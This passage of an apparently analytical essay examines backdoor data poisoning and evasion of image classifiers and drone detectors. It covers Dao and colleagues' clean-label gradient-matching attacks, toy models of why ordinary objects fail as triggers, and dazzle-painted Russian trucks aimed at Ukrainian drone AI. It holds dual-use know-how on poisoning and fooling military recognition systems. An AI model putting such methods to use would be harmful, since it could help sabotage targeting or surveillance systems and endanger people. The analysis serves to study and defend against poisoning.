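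The poisoned recordings had false labels, so this was not a clean-label attack. The researchers also chose which moments of each recording to poison and used a computer to splice those frames into clean recordings, which someone who only places objects in a scene can't do. The radar was 0.8 to 2 meters from the person and tracked movement over time instead of forming a picture of the ground.

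## Can an attacker poison a model only by placing objects in the scene?

An attacker who can only place objects in a scene cannot use the false labels and spliced recordings of the radar experiment. The closest published test of such an attacker is a side comparison in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong of VinUniversity. The first version of the study, from 2024, and the final version, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, give different results for this comparison.

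### Sunglasses, beards and tennis balls

The team wanted a network to mistake one person for another whenever the first person wore a certain object. It collected 3,344 ordinary photographs of ten volunteers and 9,790 photographs of them with one of seven objects, including sunglasses and a fake beard, then added photographs of 90 people from a public collection of faces. For a second task, which used 46 kinds of mammal, the team collected 1,406 pictures of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. It tried to make a network classify a cat with the ball as a koala and a cat with the phone as a red panda.

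The victim fine-tunes a pretrained network, as most builders of reconnaissance models do. The attacker knows the network's design and can edit image files but not their labels. A program takes a tenth of the target class, between 26 and 30 pictures, and alters each color value by up to 16/255. The most successful version uses gradient matching, which edits the pictures so that their training gradient resembles the gradient from photographs of another person wearing the object, treated as if they were labeled with the target person's name. The object is not visible in the edited pictures.

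The team also ran simpler attacks for comparison. In the one it called naive, the attacker adds unedited photographs of the second person wearing the object, correctly labeled with that person's name. An attacker who could only place ordinary objects in the scene could do no more than this. In another, the attacker adds photographs of the first person wearing the object, falsely labeled with the second person's name.

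| Trigger | Layers retrained | Naive attack | Real photographs with false labels | Edited files with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last | 0.0% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| Sunglasses | All | 0.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | Last | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | All | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | Last | 0.0% | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| Tennis ball | All | 0.1% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
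| Phone | Last | 0.0% | 77.9% | 87.1% |
| Phone | All | 0.0% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The team designed the edits on half of the trigger photographs and then tested on all of them, which may make the edited files look slightly more effective than they are but can't explain a gap this wide.

The animal rows are weaker evidence than the face rows because the team had no photographs of koalas with tennis balls or red pandas with phones. For the naive attack, it pasted pictures of the objects into the animal photographs instead. Pasted objects make poor training material. When the team pasted a phone into cat pictures and labeled them "red panda", the fully retrained network misread only 1.2 percent of real photographs of cats with phones, compared with 56.4 percent when the mislabeled pictures showed a real phone. But pasting doesn't fully explain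 the naive attack's failure. When the team retrained only the last layer, pasted tennis balls under false labels worked 72.6 percent of the time, and the naive attack still scored zero.

The same comparison casts doubt on the finding in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* that digitally inserted triggers could stand in for real ones during training. In the fully retrained face network, digitally pasted sunglasses under false labels worked 17.3 percent of the time, while real ones worked 99.5 percent of the time. A researcher who tests painted trucks by pasting the paint onto pictures could be similarly misled.

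### Why an ordinary object teaches the network so little

A toy model makes the reason easier to see. Suppose the network chooses between two people with a single score

$$s=a f+b p$$

where $f$ is $+1$ for the target's face and $-1$ for the other person's, and $p$ is 1 if the picture shows sunglasses and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how far the network relies on the face and on the sunglasses. It gives the target a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. In ordinary training, each photograph with sunglasses changes $b$ in proportion to the gap between the right answer (1 for the target, 0 for the other person) and that probability.

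Suppose the network already recognizes faces well but doesn't use sunglasses, so that $a=5$ and $b=0$. A photograph of the target in sunglasses gets a probability of 0.993, only 0.007 below its label of 1, so training on it barely changes $b$. A photograph of the other person in sunglasses, falsely labeled as the target, gets a probability of 0.007. It is 0.993 below its label, so it raises $b$ almost 150 times as much. The backdoor works only once $b$ exceeds $a$, because the sunglasses then affect the output more than the other person's face does.

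The naive photographs fail because the network can predict the label from the face alone, so it doesn't learn to rely on anything else. The edited files avoid this problem because gradient matching makes them affect training in nearly the same way as the falsely labeled photographs. When the team magnified its edits, the outlines of sunglasses and beards appeared in the faces, and several features of a tennis ball appeared in a koala picture.

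The team also tested an older method. The attacker first alters the target's pictures so that a network has trouble recognizing them, then pastes in the object so that it becomes the easiest clue to learn. This method reached 12.6 percent with the fake beard when only the last layer was retrained, and 1.7 percent or less everywhere else. The pasted objects may have made it less effective.

The edits contained information about the cat and the ball together, which a real tennis ball on the ground does not. A painted pattern designed by a program might also contain such information, so the naive attack's zeros don't rule out using one. But they suggest that an owner would gain little by simply putting a conspicuous object on every truck.

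### The pair of faces where it worked

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the study, tested five pairs of people. The naive attack had a success rate of zero on four pairs. On the fifth, it succeeded 35 percent of the time in one test and 81.5 percent in another. Editing the files of a tenth of the target's pictures, with changes of up to 16/255, succeeded more than 97 percent of the time on all five pairs.

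In the fifth pair, the data already favored the trigger before the attacker did anything. In an example from an appendix, one target's ordinary photographs included eyeglasses, and 26 percent of attempts succeeded without the attacker adding any pictures. The same thing happens in the toy model, where $b$ starts above zero if the target often wears glasses and few others do. If the network also recognizes the target's face only weakly, with $a=1$ instead of 5, each naive photograph pushes $b$ about 40 times as hard, and $b$ doesn't have to move nearly as far.

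The network also mattered. On VGG16, an older design, the naive attack worked 98.6 percent of the time for one pair of classes and 63.8 percent for another. The final version of the study reports that the naive attack failed in all settings, which is true of the eight it lists. But the study drew one pair of classes at random for each trigger and used one network for faces and one for animals, so its main results couldn't reveal such exceptions.

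An attacker who only places objects might therefore succeed occasionally, depending on the victim's data and network, which the attacker cannot see. The success of the edited files also depended on the network. Poisons designed on ResNet18 worked 81.5 percent of the time on that network and at most 0.4 percent of the time on three others. Designing them on all four networks at once raised the rates to between 37.2 and 93.7 percent.

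The exception also suggests that an object can mislead a model if it appears with a class throughout the data. Patel and colleagues arranged this in their driving simulator by giving each traffic light color its own animal. An army that owns every truck of a type can arrange it too, but someone trying to fool a face recognition system rarely can, because other people supply most of the pictures.

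### Poisons in plain sight

Most research on clean-label poisons requires the change to be invisible. Dao's team, for example, criticized an earlier method for using conspicuous patches. The requirement makes sense for files from the internet, where a strange patch on a photograph of a dog suggests tampering.

A drone's picture of a striped truck is accurate. The labeler draws a box around the truck and writes "truck", and any reviewer would agree. Neither has a reason to reject the image, even if they notice the stripes. The detector's builders may want it, because a detector that has seen only green trucks needs examples of other colors.

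*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2023) kept the correct labels and used a program to design a visible trigger instead of using an everyday object. The poisoned examples made up less than 0.5 percent of the target class and 0.05 percent of the whole training set. The trained network put arbitrary pictures with the trigger into the target class, including pictures where the trigger was physically present in the scene. Ordinary objects failed even when 10 percent of the class was poisoned, so the design of the pattern appears to matter far more than the number of pictures. However, the poisoned training examples were edited files, and JPEG compression almost entirely stopped the method from working in the test by Branch and colleagues.

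Detectors may also be easier to mislead with simple patterns than the classifiers in Dao's study. Cheng and colleagues' colored squares worked even though they were plain noise. A detector probably responds at first to an odd square on empty ground, which gives training something to correct. Sunglasses on a familiar face do not provoke such a response. The T-shirt attack in *TransCAB* and Chen and colleagues' poisons against turning cars don't settle the question, because both relied on edited files. Nobody has run the naive comparison on a detector with a real object in the training scenes.

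An attacker who paints objects openly also does not have to limit the contrast, but Dao's results suggest that this helps less than one might expect. Dao's team varied both the contrast limit and the share of the class that it edited, using the tennis ball and a fully retrained network.

| Share of the target class edited | Limit 4/255 | Limit 16/255 | Limit 48/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2% | 16.5% | 36.5% |
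| 5% | 36.3% | 39.1% | 50.7% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| 30% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 87.1% |

Stronger changes helped when the attacker edited few pictures, but when they edited many, the strongest changes did worse than moderate ones, perhaps because they obscured the features the network was meant to learn. Adding pictures helped at every limit in the table, except for one step at 48/255 where the rate barely changed.

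A visible trigger is easier for the model's builder to counter. A hidden backdoor is hard to find because nobody knows which trigger to look for. Dao's team tried 15 defenses against its invisible edits, and most of them failed. Two that filter the training set removed some of the poisons but often threw out many clean pictures as well, and one that repairs the finished network worked well. A builder who can see the stripes can test them directly by adding the same stripes by computer to pictures of launchers, cars and tanks and checking whether the detector's answers change. If they do, the builder can train on those striped pictures with their correct labels or drop the striped trucks from the training set. A program that screens for patches might drop the trucks even without this test.

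The paint also has to stay the same from the training flight until the mission, perhaps for months, and all that time it makes the truck easier for people to spot.

### The striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of Russian army trucks in bold black-and-white paint. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of zebra-like lines and one of leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the tires. The likely purpose is to confuse the image recognition in Ukrainian drones such as the US-made Hornet, which has been striking Russian supply routes.

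Dazzle paint on trucks would be evasion rather than poisoning. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, explains in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", so they no longer resemble the classifier's training pictures. Nobody has published a measurement of how well this works. United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone commander who says the paint won't prevent strikes at all, though a commander would be unlikely to admit it if it did. Thermal cameras detect the engine's heat regardless of the paint's pattern.

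The defender can respond by retraining the model. In *Zebra Trucks*, a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Chapple writes that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to be useful only briefly. Humphreys estimates that retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the paint and restart the cycle. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense innovation platform, told the same broadcaster that Ukrainian developers do adapt their systems.

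None of these reports describes the paint as an attempt at poisoning. But one can infer from them that a defender who retrained would deliberately collect many correctly labeled pictures of a pattern the opponent chose and add them to the training set.

Newdick thinks a drone could learn to target the stripes themselves, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building (*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, Modern Ghana, 2026, reprinted from France 24). Such a detector would have learned a false rule even though its training pictures were accurate. Marijan is describing an accident that would put civilians at risk.

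In the toy model, stripes that confuse the detector would also influence training more than sunglasses on a familiar face. Suppose the paint lowers the detector's confidence that it sees a truck to 0.3. The gap that training has to close is then 0.7, about 100 times the gap for the target in sunglasses. Training might close it by making the detector associate stripes with trucks.

Ordinary retraining would still be more likely to cancel the pattern's effect than to turn it into a backdoor. Retraining directly teaches the detector to recognize striped trucks, so the paint no longer hides them. For a backdoor, the stripes would also have to outweigh the shape of some other vehicle, so that the detector classified a striped launcher as a truck. But the detector could just as well learn to recognize the truck's shape despite the stripes, and the plain trucks in the training set keep rewarding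 it for using shape.

Any striped object of another class strongly counteracts the poison. In the toy model, put "truck" in place of the target and suppose $b$ has grown to 5, the point at which stripes begin to outweigh shape. Another striped truck then has a gap of only 0.00005, while a striped launcher labeled "launcher" has a gap of 0.5. One such launcher lowers $b$ about 11,000 times as much as one more truck raises it. A real network has millions of weights and won't follow that ratio, but the imbalance is in the same direction. Striped awnings and road crossings in the background would have a similar effect.

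Repeated repainting also hinders poisoning, because a trigger has to stay the same while paint meant for evasion has to keep changing to stay unfamiliar. By June 1, swirls had already appeared alongside the stripes.

If the stripes do fool any detectors, the cause may be an older pattern in the training data. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told the broadcaster that Russian vehicles often share camouflage schemes and markings, which detectors learn as part of what identifies them. Years of correctly labeled pictures may have taught the detectors to rely on standard paint, which repainting removes. This resembles what Patel and colleagues did with their billboards, except that nobody appears to have planned it.

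### How much of a class one truck can fill

Humphreys's figure of thousands of images raises the question of how many a single truck could supply. If a truck appears on $k$ passes, the builders keep $v$ pictures from each, and the class already has $n$ other examples, the truck's share of the class is

$$\text{share}=\frac{kv}{n+kv}$$

A class of 800 examples would be about average for the TNO collection, which had about 2,400 examples in three classes. A drone that flew over the same parked truck twice a day for 30 days would make 60 passes.

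| Pictures the builders keep | Number | Share of the truck class | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three per pass | 180 | 18.4% | 7.0% |
| One per pass | 60 | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| One per week | 4 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| One in total | 1 | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Dataset builders' habits change the result 180-fold, even if the owner does nothing. A builder who wants 2,000 pictures of striped trucks could get them from about a dozen trucks in a month. If the builder added them to 800 ordinary examples, they would make up 71 percent of the class, and almost every striped object in the training set would be a truck.

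Poisoning rates also mean little unless we know whether they are shares of one class or of the whole training set. Dao's team poisoned 10 percent of a class, which was less than 0.3 percent of the training set because there were 46 or 100 classes. In a set with three classes of equal size, 10 percent of one class is about 3 percent of the whole set.

Some training samples contribute more to a backdoor attack's success than others, but early clean-label attacks poisoned samples at random, according to *Wicked Oddities* by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues. *Wicked Oddities* proposes choosing which samples to poison. The truck's owner can't do this because the opponent decides which frames to keep. Sixty pictures of one truck in one parking space also repeat much of the same information.

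Poisoning a large share of the class wouldn't help if the network learns nothing from the pattern. In this example, a tenth of the class would take 89 photographs, which the drone would collect in 15 days at three per pass. Dao's face tests also poisoned a tenth, and the naive attack scored zero.
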